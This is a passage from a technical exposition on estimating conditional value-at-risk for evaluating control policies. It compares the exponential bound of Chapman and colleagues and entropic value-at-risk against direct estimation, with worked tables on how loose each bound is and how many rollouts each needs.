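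The alternative is to assume something about how quickly large losses become rare. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) treats unbounded losses that are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tail falls off at least as fast as that of a normal distribution of a given width. Under this assumption, a loss of H can have a probability of 1 in 10,000 only if H is moderate, which excludes the policy in the argument above.

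A later paper, *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020), uses the ordinary plug-in estimate for sub-Gaussian and other light-tailed losses. For heavy-tailed losses, it assumes only a bound on some moment, such as the mean of L², and uses an estimator that truncates the data.

A short calculation shows why a moment limit is enough. Suppose losses are never negative and E[L²] is at most M. Capping every loss at c removes max(L − c, 0), which is at most L²/(4c). The cap therefore lowers CVaR by at most M/(4αc). With M = 1 and α = 0.01, a cap of 250 lowers it by at most 0.1. The capped losses have a known maximum, so the evaluator can apply a guarantee for bounded losses and add 0.1 to the result. A higher cap reduces this correction but increases the sampling margin, because the capped losses can span a wider range.

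In a 2026 preprint that Mansouri cites, Mulumudi and colleagues extend this work to heavy-tailed and partly corrupted training data.

Stronger assumptions save more rollouts. If an evaluator knows that losses are normal, CVaR is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, 3.37 at α = 0.001, and all n rollouts help estimate both. A standard error of 0.1 then takes about 670 rollouts, compared with 14,437 for the plug-in estimate. This doesn't contradict the lower bounds, because their hard cases are not normal. But if the losses are normal except for a disaster in one run in a thousand, 670 rollouts will miss the disaster about half the time, and the formula will then give a CVaR that is far too low. The same rollouts can't confirm that losses are normal, because the assumption concerns losses larger than any they contain.

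### CVaR at every step

So far, we have applied CVaR once, to the loss of a whole rollout, but some planning methods apply it at every step. They take the CVaR over possible next states, where the value of each state is itself the CVaR of what follows. Wang and colleagues describe this iterated CVaR as more conservative than the CVaR of the total loss, and it can take many more samples to estimate.

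Suppose a system runs for H steps. At each step it moves closer to failure with probability α, and otherwise it becomes safe for good. The loss is 1 if all H moves are bad and 0 otherwise. Just before the last step, failure has probability α, so the CVaR there is 1. One step earlier, the system reaches that state with probability α, so the CVaR is again 1. Repeating this back to the start gives an iterated CVaR of 1, although a rollout fails with probability only α^H. The ordinary CVaR of the same loss is α^(H−1).

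The worst-reweighting form of CVaR can make an outcome up to 1/α times as likely at each step, so over H steps it can make the outcome up to 1/α^H times as likely.

By the two-policy argument, distinguishing this system from one that never fails takes about 3/α^H complete rollouts. With three steps, that is 3,000 at α = 0.1 and 3 million at α = 0.01, compared with 30 and 300 for a single application of CVaR. The number grows as a power of 1/α because rollouts must reach the dangerous states by chance. If a simulator can start from any state, and the evaluator knows which states to start from, the evaluator could test each of the three steps separately with about 3/α runs, or roughly 900 in total at α = 0.01.

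## How does an expectation of an exponential bound CVaR, and how loose is the bound?

The upper bound of Chapman and colleagues replaces the average over the worst fraction α of runs with an average over all runs. Each loss L enters this average as exp(θL), where θ is a positive number, the exponential rate, that the evaluator chooses. At θ = 0.22, for example, a loss of 0 counts as 1 and a loss of 20 counts as 81, so large losses dominate the average even when they are rare. The average is the exponential moment M(θ) = E[exp(θL)], and the bound is

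CVaR_α(L) ≤ B(θ) = (1/θ) ln(M(θ)/α)

It holds for every θ at which M(θ) is finite.

### The derivation

The proof combines two inequalities. One of them uses the reweighting form of CVaR. Let ξ be the worst allowed reweighting, so that E[ξL] equals CVaR. The exponential function is convex, and Jensen's inequality then says that the exponential of a mean is never larger than the mean of the exponentials. Applied to the reweighted probabilities, it gives

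exp(θ × CVaR_α(L)) ≤ E[ξ exp(θL)] ≤ CVaR_α(exp(θL))

The last step holds because ξ is also an allowed reweighting for exp(θL), and CVaR is the largest mean that any allowed reweighting produces.

The other inequality replaces the tail average with an ordinary mean. If a quantity Y is never negative, setting s = 0 in the minimum form of CVaR gives CVaR_α(Y) ≤ E[Y]/α. The worst fraction α of cases contributes α × CVaR to the mean of Y, and the remaining cases cannot contribute less than zero. An exponential is always positive, even if the loss is negative, so we can take Y = exp(θL). Together, the two inequalities give

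exp(θ × CVaR_α(L)) ≤ M(θ)/α

Taking logarithms and dividing by θ gives B(θ).

Policy B from the first section has the ten losses 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 5 and 20, and a CVaR of 12.5 at α = 0.2. At θ = 0.22, the exponential of θ × CVaR is 15.6, the CVaR of the exponentials is 42.2, and M(θ)/α is 46.9. Taking logarithms and dividing by θ converts these back to the scale of the losses, giving 12.5, 17.0 and 17.5. The bound overstates the CVaR by 5, and 4.5 of that comes from Jensen's inequality.

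### The theorem for whole runs

Chapman and colleagues prove the bound for the loss G, the largest violation g(X_t) at any time during a run. Their Theorem 1 states that

CVaR_α(G) ≤ (1/θ) ln( E[ Σ exp(θ g(X_t)) ] / α )

where the sum runs over the times t = 0, 1, …, T. It adds one step to the derivation above. The exponential of the largest violation is one of the terms in the sum and the other terms are positive, so exp(θG) is never larger than the sum.

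The thermostat run in the first section had violations of −0.4, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2 degrees, so G = 0.3. At θ = 10, the logarithm of the sum of exponentials, divided by θ, is 0.303, almost equal to G. At θ = 1 it is 1.32, because the four terms are then similar in size.

An evaluator with complete rollouts can compute G for each one and average exp(θG) instead of using the sum, which leads to a bound that is at least as tight. The sum is useful for finding a good policy because it replaces a maximum over time with a total over time, which standard planning methods for a known model can minimise. The right-hand side of the theorem is never less than CVaR, so any starting state that keeps it within a limit also keeps CVaR within that limit.

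Chapman and colleagues write that the right-hand side of the bound "can be estimated more readily" than CVaR when α is small. Because α appears only outside the expectation, one estimate of the expectation can be used for every α. The theorem doesn't include the number of samples needed for that estimate.

The theorem assumes that g is bounded and that θ is at least 1, but the proof works for any positive θ. Whether θ is at least 1 also depends on the units of the loss, because θ is measured in units of one over the loss. For example, a rate of 1 per metre is the same as a rate of 0.01 per centimetre. Changing the units of the loss without rescaling θ gives a different bound.

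### The best choice of θ

Since B(θ) is valid at every rate, the evaluator may as well use the smallest value. Ahmadi-Javid (2012), in *Entropic Value-at-Risk*, introduced this minimum as a risk measure of its own:

EVaR_α(L) = min over θ > 0 of B(θ)

For policy B at α = 0.2, the best rate is about θ = 0.22, where the bound equals the Entropic Value-at-Risk (EVaR) of 17.5. At θ = 0.1 the bound is 21.7, which is uninformative because no loss exceeds 20.

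Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler (2017), in *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces*, work out when a finite rate θ minimizes the bound B(θ). B(θ) grows without limit as θ approaches 0, and it approaches the maximum loss as θ grows. If the maximum loss has a probability below α, some finite θ minimizes B(θ), and EVaR is below the maximum loss. If the maximum loss has a probability of α or more, no finite θ minimizes B(θ), and EVaR equals the maximum loss. CVaR also equals the maximum loss in that case, so the bound is exact.

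EVaR is also coherent, unlike B(θ) at a fixed rate. If every loss doubles, EVaR doubles, because the best rate halves.

The bound has an older relative in Chernoff's inequality, which limits the probability of a large loss:

P(L ≥ z) ≤ M(θ) exp(−θz)

*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) sets the right-hand side equal to α and solves for the threshold, using returns instead of losses. For losses, the solution is z = B(θ). A loss of B(θ) or more therefore has probability at most α, so B(θ) is an upper bound on VaR.

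CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α, so applying Chernoff's inequality at each level and averaging the results gives a bound on CVaR. That bound is B(θ) + 1/θ, which is 1/θ larger than the bound from the two-step derivation. *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2017) reports a result that also avoids the extra term: CVaR is the smallest coherent risk measure that depends only on the distribution of the loss and is never below VaR. EVaR also meets these conditions, so it cannot be below CVaR.

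The same result qualifies a common description of EVaR. Akella and colleagues call it the tightest upper bound for VaR and CVaR, derived from Chernoff's inequality. EVaR is the tightest bound that this inequality gives, but CVaR is a tighter bound on VaR.

Ahmadi-Javid introduced EVaR because many optimisation problems that are intractable with CVaR can be solved efficiently with EVaR. One reason is that the exponential moment of a sum of independent losses is the product of their exponential moments. Mishura, Ralchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of the Entropic Risk Measure EVaR in Relation to Selected Distributions*, count the lack of such a rule among CVaR's important disadvantages.

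### EVaR as a worst mean

EVaR has a reweighting form of its own. CVaR limits how much more likely any single outcome may become. EVaR limits the relative entropy of the new distribution Q with respect to the original P. Relative entropy is another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and in terms of the weights ξ it is E[ξ ln ξ]. EVaR is the largest mean loss under any Q whose relative entropy is at most ln(1/α):

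EVaR_α(L) = max over Q of E_Q[L], where D(Q‖P) ≤ ln(1/α)

One half of this statement follows from an inequality associated with Donsker and Varadhan, which Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler extend to a wider class of losses. For every distribution Q that makes no impossible outcome possible,

θ × E_Q[L] ≤ ln M(θ) + D(Q‖P)

If the relative entropy is at most ln(1/α), dividing by θ shows that the mean loss under Q is at most B(θ). This holds at every rate, and so the mean loss is at most EVaR. For the other half, Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler give the distribution that reaches the limit. If the best rate θ* is finite, the worst weights are

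ξ = exp(θ*L)/M(θ*)

The set of distributions in this formula contains every reweighting that CVaR allows. CVaR's weights ξ are at most 1/α, so ln ξ is at most ln(1/α). The relative entropy is the average of ln ξ under the new distribution, so it is also at most ln(1/α). EVaR is therefore a maximum over a set that includes all of CVaR's reweightings, which proves again that CVaR is at most EVaR.

For policy B at α = 0.2, the worst distribution under the entropy rule gives the loss of 20 a probability of about 0.86, compared with 0.5 under CVaR's rule. The entropy rule limits the average of ln ξ, but a single weight can exceed 1/α if others are low enough.

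With standard normal losses, the worst distribution for EVaR is another normal distribution with the same spread and a higher mean. Shifting the mean by μ gives a relative entropy of μ²/2, so at α = 0.01 the mean can rise to √(2 ln 100) ≈ 3.03. CVaR's rule excludes every such shift, however small, because the ratio of the two normal densities has no upper limit. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler therefore interpret EVaR as a measure of model risk. Because B(θ) also limits the mean loss in every environment that the entropy rule allows, its extra margin is useful to an evaluator who worries that conditions will drift after testing, but not to one who only wants to know how bad the worst 1% of runs are under test conditions.

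EVaR, like CVaR, ignores outcomes that the original distribution rules out. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026) point out in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* that a limit on relative entropy keeps the probability of such outcomes at zero. In their small example, a transition near a cliff, the assumed model gave the fall zero probability, and the expected value was 57.5. With a relative-entropy limit of 0.25, the worst expected value was −3.4, and the fall still had zero probability. A limit of the same size on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move between states, allowed the fall a probability of 0.40, and the worst expected value was −345. Raising the relative-entropy limit would still have left the fall with zero probability, because giving an excluded outcome any probability makes the relative entropy infinite.

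### Three sources of slack

Chapman and colleagues divide the error in their theorem into three parts, one for each inequality in the proof.

Using the sum in place of the maximum loosens the bound by at most ln(T+1)/θ, and it reaches that limit when the violation is the same at every time in every run. With 13 readings, the limit is 2.6 degrees at θ = 1 per degree and 0.26 degrees at θ = 10. The thermostat's permitted range is one degree wide, so θ = 1 would be far too low.

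Chapman and colleagues bound the part of the gap that comes from Jensen's inequality by (1/θ) times the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest possible values of the sum. If g lies between g_min and g_max, this bound can be as large as g_max − g_min, the entire range of the violation, whatever θ is. The actual gap is near zero at small θ and never shrinks as θ rises. When θ is large, the largest losses dominate the mean of the exponentials, and the result approaches the maximum loss.

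One step in the bound replaces the tail average (CVaR) of the exponentials with their mean divided by α. Chapman and colleagues remark that this step is poor as α approaches 0. It adds at most ln(1/α)/θ, because the CVaR of the exponentials is at least their mean. It adds little if most of the sum of the exponentials comes from the worst fraction α of runs.

Changing θ moves the parts of the excess in opposite directions. Policy B has a single loss per run, so the maximum adds no error. At α = 0.2, its CVaR is 12.5, and the excess over that value divides as follows.

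| Rate θ | Jensen gap | Step to the mean | Bound B(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 21.7 |
| 0.22 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 17.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 18.6 |
| 1 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 19.3 |

*A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues, 2019), an earlier conference paper by some of the same researchers, uses the same sum of exponentials but keeps its CVaR instead of taking the last step to the mean. The resulting bound is tighter, but it still requires computing a CVaR at level α, and the planning method must also track a changing risk level alongside the state of the system. The paper states that raising the exponential rate reduces the gap. This is correct for the error from the maximum, but the Jensen gap grows with the rate, so raising the rate will not usually bring the total to zero. In the table, the Jensen column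 alone is the gap that remains when the CVaR of the exponentials is kept, and it is smallest at the lowest rate.

### What the fat-tail condition requires

Chapman and colleagues expect the step to the mean to work well when the distribution has a fat upper tail, and their Lemma 4 makes this precise. Let Y be the sum of exponentials, and let m be the contribution of the worst fraction α of outcomes to the mean of Y, divided by the contribution of the rest. The step then adds ln(1 + 1/m)/θ to the bound.

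In their examples, Y is log-normal (its logarithm is normally distributed) and α is 0.05. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the tail contributes 0.42 to the mean and the rest contributes 1.2, so m is about 0.35. Dividing the mean by α then overstates the CVaR of Y by a factor of 3.9. If the standard deviation is 2, the tail contributes 4.7 and the rest 2.7, so m is about 1.7 and the factor is 1.6.

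The condition applies to Y, not to the loss L, so it doesn't imply that the bound suits heavy-tailed losses. In the simplest case, with one time point, Y is exp(θL), which means a log-normal Y corresponds to a normal loss. For standard normal losses, the standard deviation of ln Y is θ, so the two examples are the same loss at θ = 1 and θ = 2. An evaluator can make the tail of Y fatter by raising the rate θ.

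In this example, raising θ from 1 to 2 reduces the step to the mean from 1.35 to 0.22 but increases the Jensen gap from 0.08 to 0.21. The bound falls from 3.50 to 2.50, while the true CVaR is 2.06. The bound is tightest at θ = 2.45, where it also equals 2.45. A fat tail in Y therefore removes one part of the error but adds to another, so satisfying the condition in Lemma 4 does not make the whole bound tight.

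### The gap for particular losses

Mishura and colleagues collect exact formulas for the EVaR of several common distributions. For standard normal losses it is √(2 ln(1/α)). For exponential losses with mean 1, it is the larger solution w of the equation

w − ln w = 1 + ln(1/α)

The right-hand side is the CVaR of the same losses, so the gap between EVaR and CVaR is the logarithm of EVaR. For the rare-failure policy, EVaR is the raised failure probability at which the relative entropy reaches ln(1/α). The next table gives the results at α = 0.01 and divides the gap at the best rate into its two parts. It also includes the Pareto losses from the second section, which exceed x with probability 1/x³, and losses that are themselves log-normal.

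| Loss | CVaR | EVaR | Best θ | Jensen gap | Step to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 2.67 | 3.03 | 3.03 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 5.61 | 7.64 | 0.87 | 1.34 | 0.69 |
| Rare failure, p = 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 8.0 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Pareto | 6.96 | infinite | none | – | – |
| Log-normal, standard | 15.2 | infinite | none | – | – |

For normal losses, EVaR is 14% higher than the true CVaR, which many evaluators would accept. It is 36% higher for exponential losses and seven and a half times the true value for the rare-failure policy. In all three cases, at the best rate, the Jensen gap adds more to the error than the step to the mean does, although Chapman and colleagues single out that step as the poor one.

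Another way to measure the excess is to find the level at which CVaR equals this EVaR. That level is about 0.003 for normal losses and about 0.0013 for the other two. An evaluator who limits EVaR at α = 0.01 is in effect limiting CVaR at a level three to eight times smaller.

For yes-or-no failures, the bound can be stricter than ratios like these suggest. Suppose a policy passes if its tail risk at α = 0.01 is at most 0.5. It may fail up to 5 times in 1,000 runs if judged by CVaR, but only once in 40,000 if judged by EVaR, which is 200 times stricter. With a limit of 0.1, CVaR allows one failure in 1,000 runs, while EVaR requires a failure probability below about 4 × 10⁻²², which is too low for any testing programme to establish.

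The comment that the bound is poor as α approaches 0 is correct when θ stays fixed. For example, θ = 8 is best for the rare-failure policy at α = 0.01, but at α = 0.0001 it gives a bound of 1.32, although no loss exceeds 1. If the evaluator chooses a new θ for each level, the relative error shrinks in all three examples.

| Level α | Normal: CVaR | Normal: EVaR | Exponential: CVaR | Exponential: EVaR | Rare failure: CVaR | Rare failure: EVaR |
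|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 2.15 | 3.30 | 4.89 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 3.03 | 5.61 | 7.64 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 3.72 | 7.91 | 10.23 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 4.29 | 10.21 | 12.76 | 1 | 1 |

A single expectation gives a valid bound at every level, but a rate that gives a tight bound at one level may give a loose one at another. For normal losses, the best rate is 2.15 at α = 0.1 and 4.29 at α = 0.0001. Using a rate of 2.15 at α = 0.0001 raises the bound from 4.29 to 5.36. An evaluator who wants tight bounds at several levels therefore needs the exponential moment at several rates.

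EVaR changes slowly with the level. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler prove that, for nonnegative losses, moving from level α to a smaller level α′ multiplies EVaR by at most ln(1/α′)/ln(1/α). Going from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore at most doubles EVaR, whereas the CVaR of the rare-failure policy rises tenfold. An evaluator who knows EVaR at α = 0.1 can double it to get an upper bound on CVaR at α = 0.01. For the rare-failure policy, this bound is 0.86, while the true CVaR is 0.1.

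### The harmless runs matter too

Unlike CVaR, the exponential bound depends on the losses outside the tail. If policy B's eight mildest losses were all −100, its CVaR at α = 0.2 would still be 12.5, but its EVaR would fall from 17.5 to 14.1. According to both Akella and colleagues and Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler, the gap between EVaR and CVaR disappears in the limit where all losses outside the tail go to minus infinity. The exponentials of those losses then go to zero, so including them in the mean does not loosen the bound, and a low rate can make the Jensen gap as small as desired.

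The choice of g can therefore affect the bound even if it leaves the tail unchanged. For example, safe runs have smaller exponentials if g is negative rather than zero inside the permitted set.

If losses are never negative, every exponential is at least 1, and so is their mean. The bound then has a floor:

B(θ) ≥ ln(1/α)/θ

The floor applies even to a policy whose loss is always 0. At α = 0.01 and θ = 8, the bound for this policy is 0.58, while its true CVaR is 0. For the policy that fails once in 1,000 runs, the bound is 0.75 and the true CVaR is 0.1. To report a bound below a limit r, an evaluator needs a rate θ above ln(1/α)/r, which is 46 for r = 0.1 and α = 0.01.

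A high rate lowers the floor but increases the weight of rare failures. An example by Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler shows the result. Suppose a loss of H occurs with a probability p below α, and the loss is otherwise 0. The exponential moment is at least 1 and also at least p × exp(θH). The first fact gives a lower limit on B(θ) that falls as θ rises, and the second gives one that rises with θ. They cross at θ = ln(1/p)/H, which shows that

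EVaR_α(L) ≥ H × ln(1/α)/ln(1/p)

The CVaR of the same loss is H × p/α, so making the failure a thousand times rarer divides CVaR by a thousand. At α = 0.01, when p goes from one in a thousand to one in a million, the lower limit on EVaR falls only from 0.67 × H to 0.33 × H. The exponential bound therefore falls much less than CVaR when rare failures become rarer.

### Losses for which the bound is infinite

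The bound requires the exponential moment to be finite for some positive rate θ, but for some losses it is infinite for every positive θ. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler mention the log-normal distribution as an example. The exponential of a log-normal loss grows faster than the probability of large losses falls, so its mean is infinite. The same is true of Pareto losses. Mishura and colleagues count it as a shortcoming of EVaR that it cannot be applied to such distributions. Exponential losses are a borderline case, since with a mean of 1 their exponential moment is finite only for θ below 1.

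The exponential bound fails for both the log-normal and the Pareto losses in the table, even though their CVaR is finite. An evaluator may not notice, because the average of exp(θL) over any set of rollouts is finite even when the expectation it is meant to estimate is infinite.

Chapman and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that g is bounded. An evaluator can ensure this by capping the losses, but the bound then depends heavily on the cap. For the Pareto losses at α = 0.01, EVaR is at least 33 with a cap of 100 and at least 222 with a cap of 1,000, by the inequality in the previous subsection, while the CVaR is about 7 with either cap.

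## Does the exponential expectation take fewer samples to estimate?

With n rollouts, an evaluator can estimate the exponential bound by replacing the expectation M(θ) with an average over the observed losses:

M̂(θ) = (1/n) Σ exp(θLᵢ)

B̂(θ) = (1/θ) ln(M̂(θ)/α)

All n rollouts enter this average, while only about αn of them enter the direct estimate of CVaR. This makes it plausible that the bound is easier to estimate when α is small, as Chapman and colleagues claim. At low rates θ, the average does take few samples to estimate, but the bound is loose. At the rates that make the bound tight, a few large losses determine the average, so estimating it again takes many samples.

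### One average for every level

The level α enters the bound only through the known term ln(1/α)/θ, so at a fixed rate θ the sampling error of B̂(θ) is the same at every level. Halving α adds ln(2)/θ to the bound, or 0.35 at θ = 2, and requires no new rollouts, whereas it nearly doubles the number of rollouts a direct estimate needs.

The next table compares how many rollouts CVaR and the exponential average need for a standard error of 0.1 when losses are standard normal. The exponential average at θ = 2 needs 1,340, by a formula derived below.

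| Level α | CVaR | Rollouts for CVaR | Bound at θ = 2 | Rollouts for the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 371 | 2.15 | 1,340 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 2,105 | 3.30 | 1,340 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 14,437 | 4.45 | 1,340 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 109,428 | 5.61 | 1,340 |

At α = 0.1 the direct estimate needs fewer rollouts and is more accurate. At α = 0.0001 the exponential average needs about 80 times fewer rollouts, but the gap between the bound and CVaR grows from 0.40 in the top row to 1.65 in the bottom row. To keep the gap small, the evaluator has to raise θ as α falls, which steeply increases the number of rollouts needed.

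### The standard error of the bound

The variance of exp(θL) is E[exp(2θL)] − M(θ)², and dividing it by n gives the variance of the average M̂(θ). A small relative error in M̂(θ) changes its logarithm by the same amount, so to first order

standard error of B̂(θ) ≈ (1/θ) √( (E[exp(2θL)]/M(θ)² − 1)/n )

Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette use the same expansion in *Convergence of large deviation estimators* (2018). They study averages of exponentials because physicists use them to estimate the probabilities of rare fluctuations.

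For standard normal losses, M(θ) is exp(θ²/2) and the ratio in the formula is exp(θ²). A standard error of 0.1 therefore takes 100 × (exp(θ²) − 1)/θ² rollouts. The next table applies this at α = 0.0001.

| Quantity | Value | Rollouts for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bound at θ = 1 | 9.71 | 172 |
| Bound at θ = 2 | 5.61 | 1,340 |
| Bound at θ = 3 | 4.57 | 90,000 |
| Bound at θ = 4.29 (EVaR) | 4.29 | 540 million |
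| CVaR, estimated directly | 3.96 | 109,000 |

By this measure, the tightest bound takes about 5,000 times as many samples to estimate as CVaR. For normal losses, the best rate θ is √(2 ln(1/α)), which makes exp(θ²) equal to 1/α². The number of samples needed for the tightest bound therefore grows roughly as 1/α², while the number needed to estimate CVaR directly grows slightly more slowly than 1/α.

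The two methods need the same number of samples for a given standard error when θ is close to √(ln(1/α)), which is about 3.04 at α = 0.0001. The bound is then 4.55, or 0.59 above CVaR. At the other levels in the first table, the bound is also between 0.5 and 0.6 above CVaR when the methods need the same number of samples. With normal losses, the exponential average therefore has a smaller standard error than the direct estimate only if the evaluator accepts a bound at least that far above CVaR.

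A looser bound can take far fewer rollouts to estimate. If the evaluator uses half the best rate at every level, the bound is always 25% above EVaR, and the number of rollouts needed grows only as about 1/√α. At α = 0.0001, the bound is 5.36 and takes about 2,150 rollouts to estimate.

For the rare-failure policy, which fails once in 1,000 runs, the bound takes nearly as many rollouts to estimate as CVaR. At α = 0.01 and the best rate, θ = 8, reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 875 rollouts for the bound and 1,000 for CVaR. The bound is 0.75 and the CVaR is 0.1. Both estimates depend on how many failures the campaign contains, and taking exponentials of the harmless runs adds no information about that number.

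### Why a few losses dominate at high rates

Multiplying the standard normal density by exp(θx) gives a curve of the same shape centred on θ. About two-thirds of M(θ) therefore comes from losses within 1 of θ. At θ = 2, these are losses between 1 and 3, and a campaign of 1,000 rollouts has more than 150 of them. At θ = 4.29, half of M(θ) comes from losses above 4.29, which occur about once in 113,000 rollouts.

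If a campaign is too short to include the losses that matter, the largest observed loss dominates the sum. The average is then close to exp(θ × L_max)/n, which gives

B̂(θ) ≈ L_max + ln(1/(αn))/θ

In this regime, ln M̂(θ) is linear in θ with slope L_max, whereas the true ln M(θ) for normal losses is the parabola θ²/2. Rohwer and colleagues call this the linearisation effect. The estimate depends on a single rollout, as the direct estimate does when the effective tail sample size αn is 1 or less.

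The rate θ at which linearisation begins grows very slowly with the number of rollouts n. Rohwer and colleagues put it at the order of √(ln n) for normal losses, and *Limit Theorems for the Alloy-type Random Energy Model* (2018) gives the exact constants. As n grows, M̂(θ) approaches M(θ) if θ is below √(2 ln n), but its errors approach a normal distribution only if θ is below half that value. If θ is exactly √(2 ln n), M̂(θ) approaches half of M(θ).

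| Rollouts n | Errors are normal below | Average converges below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | θ = 1.9 | θ = 3.7 |
| 1,000,000 | θ = 2.6 | θ = 5.3 |

A thousandfold increase in testing thus raises the usable rate by less than half. These limits are consistent with the textbook rule that an average of many independent numbers has normal errors. *Operational risk modeled analytically II* (2015) summarises a theorem by Ben Arous and colleagues: for tails lighter than exponential, the rule holds at any fixed rate once the sample is large enough. It fails when the rate grows along with the sample, as it does when an evaluator moves to smaller levels and raises θ each time to keep the bound tight.

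### Standard errors can mislead in both directions

The formula for the standard error contains E[exp(2θL)], which depends on losses near 2θ. At θ = 4.29 this is about 8.6, and only about one rollout in 2 × 10¹⁷ has a loss above that value. The 540 million rollouts in the table are needed to average out losses that no campaign will contain, so the estimation error in a typical campaign is smaller than the standard error suggests.

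A more practical estimate of the sample size uses the largest loss a campaign observes. If that loss is x, the average captures roughly a share Φ(x − θ) of M(θ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. At θ = 4.29, the missing share lowers the bound by 0.1 when x is 4.68. About one rollout in 700,000 exceeds that loss, so a campaign needs about 700,000 rollouts to expect one that large. The same calculation gives about 100 rollouts at θ = 1, 550 at θ = 2 and 7,500 at θ = 3.

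By this count, the tightest bound needs about six times as many samples as CVaR, instead of 5,000 times as many. The bound at θ = 3, which is 15% above CVaR, needs about a fifteenth as many samples as CVaR. This is the best case for the exponential average, but at these sample sizes most campaigns give an estimate slightly too low, and a few give one much too high.

The standard error computed from the data is also too small in most campaigns, because the data rarely include the losses near 2θ. In a campaign of 90,000 rollouts at θ = 3, there is a 37% chance that no loss exceeds 4.24. When that happens, the computed standard error is about 0.02, although the true value is 0.1. For rates between half the critical rate and the critical rate, Rohwer and colleagues recommend splitting the data into several samples and measuring how much their estimates differ. Above the critical rate, they conclude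 that the estimate contains no useful information.

Ragone and Bouchet (2019), in *Computation of extremes values of time averaged observables in climate models*, use a simpler check. They ran a climate model for 1,000 simulated years, divided the run into 333 blocks of three years, and estimated the exponential moment of the average European temperature in a block. They accepted a rate only if no block contributed more than half of the sum, a threshold they call arbitrary. This check allowed rates up to 5 in their units.

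They also estimated the same quantity with an algorithm that copies the hotter simulations and drops the cooler ones. Above a rate of 3.5, the estimate from the 1,000-year run was outside the error bars of this more reliable method. The estimate was therefore wrong at some rates that passed the 50% rule. According to Ragone and Bouchet, the computation needed for direct sampling grows exponentially with the range of rates to be covered.

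The 50% rule can also miss a bad estimate when failures are yes-or-no. Take 1,000 rollouts of the rare-failure policy at θ = 8. If one rollout fails, it contributes 75% of the sum, and the rule correctly flags the estimate. In 37% of campaigns no rollout fails, so each contributes 0.1% and the estimate passes. M̂(θ) is then exactly 1, and the estimated bound at α = 0.01 is 0.58 instead of 0.75.

Rohwer and colleagues report that estimates for bounded losses converge fast at all rates. They found that 20 draws were enough for accurate results in an example with two possible outcomes, but the larger outcome had a probability of 0.4. With a failure probability of 0.001, 98% of samples of 20 draws would contain no failures.

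Choosing θ from the data does not avoid these problems. Minimising B̂(θ) over all rates θ gives the EVaR of the observed losses, with each rollout given probability 1/n. When αn is 1 or less, the largest observed loss has probability at least α, so this EVaR equals the largest loss, by the result of Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler in the previous section. The direct estimate of CVaR is also the largest loss. In a campaign this short, the exponential average can differ from the direct estimate only if the evaluator sets θ in some other way.

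### The tightest bound needs about 1/α rollouts

For losses that are not normal, a general theorem about importance sampling gives the order of magnitude of the sample size. Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution by weighting samples from another. In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in a fairly general setting that this takes about exp(D) samples, where D is the relative entropy of the distribution of interest with respect to the one that produced the samples. The estimate is unreliable with far fewer samples and accurate with far more.

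To apply this to the exponential bound, take the weights exp(θL)/M(θ). Their true mean is 1, and their average over n rollouts is M̂(θ)/M(θ), so the theorem describes when M̂(θ) is close to M(θ). At the best rate, these are the weights of the worst distribution in the reweighting form of EVaR, whose relative entropy is ln(1/α). The required number of rollouts is therefore about

exp(ln(1/α)) = 1/α

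With 1/α rollouts, the effective tail sample is 1, so we expect one rollout from the worst fraction α. Estimating the tightest exponential bound starts to become possible at about the same number of rollouts. This threshold is lower at smaller rates θ because the relative entropy is smaller. For normal losses it is exp(θ²/2), or about 7 rollouts at θ = 2 and 90 at θ = 3.

The threshold is a rough guide because it is accurate only on a logarithmic scale. The practical counts above were 550 and 7,500 rollouts at these two rates. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) restates the theorem for rare events and uses it to derive an error that shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as many samples.

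The theorem holds even when the variance is infinite. *Beyond exponential tilting* gives an example in which the mean squared error is infinite but the relative entropy is finite, so the threshold still applies. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) also finds that about exp(D) samples are still necessary in this case.

### Exponential losses

Losses with an exponential distribution are one such case. With a mean of 1, M(θ) is 1/(1−θ) for θ below 1. E[exp(2θL)] is finite only for θ below 0.5, where the standard error simplifies to

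1/√((1−2θ)n)

At a rate of θ = 0.45, estimating the bound to a standard error of 0.1 takes 1,000 rollouts, compared with 2 million for a direct estimate of CVaR at α = 0.0001. But the bound is 21.8, more than twice the CVaR of 10.21, and every rate with a finite variance gives a bound above 19.8. The tightest bound is 12.76, at θ = 0.92, which is well into the range where the variance is infinite.

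For θ between 0.5 and 1, the average still converges, but slowly. Losses larger than any that a campaign of n rollouts is likely to contain make up about n^(−(1−θ)) of M(θ). At the best rate, this share is 49% with 10,000 rollouts, and the estimated bound is typically about 0.7 too low. With 2 million rollouts, the share is still 32%, and the estimate is typically about 0.4 too low. Both estimates remain above CVaR because the true bound exceeds it by 2.5. An evaluator who only wants a number above CVaR could therefore get one from 10,000 rollouts in most campaigns.

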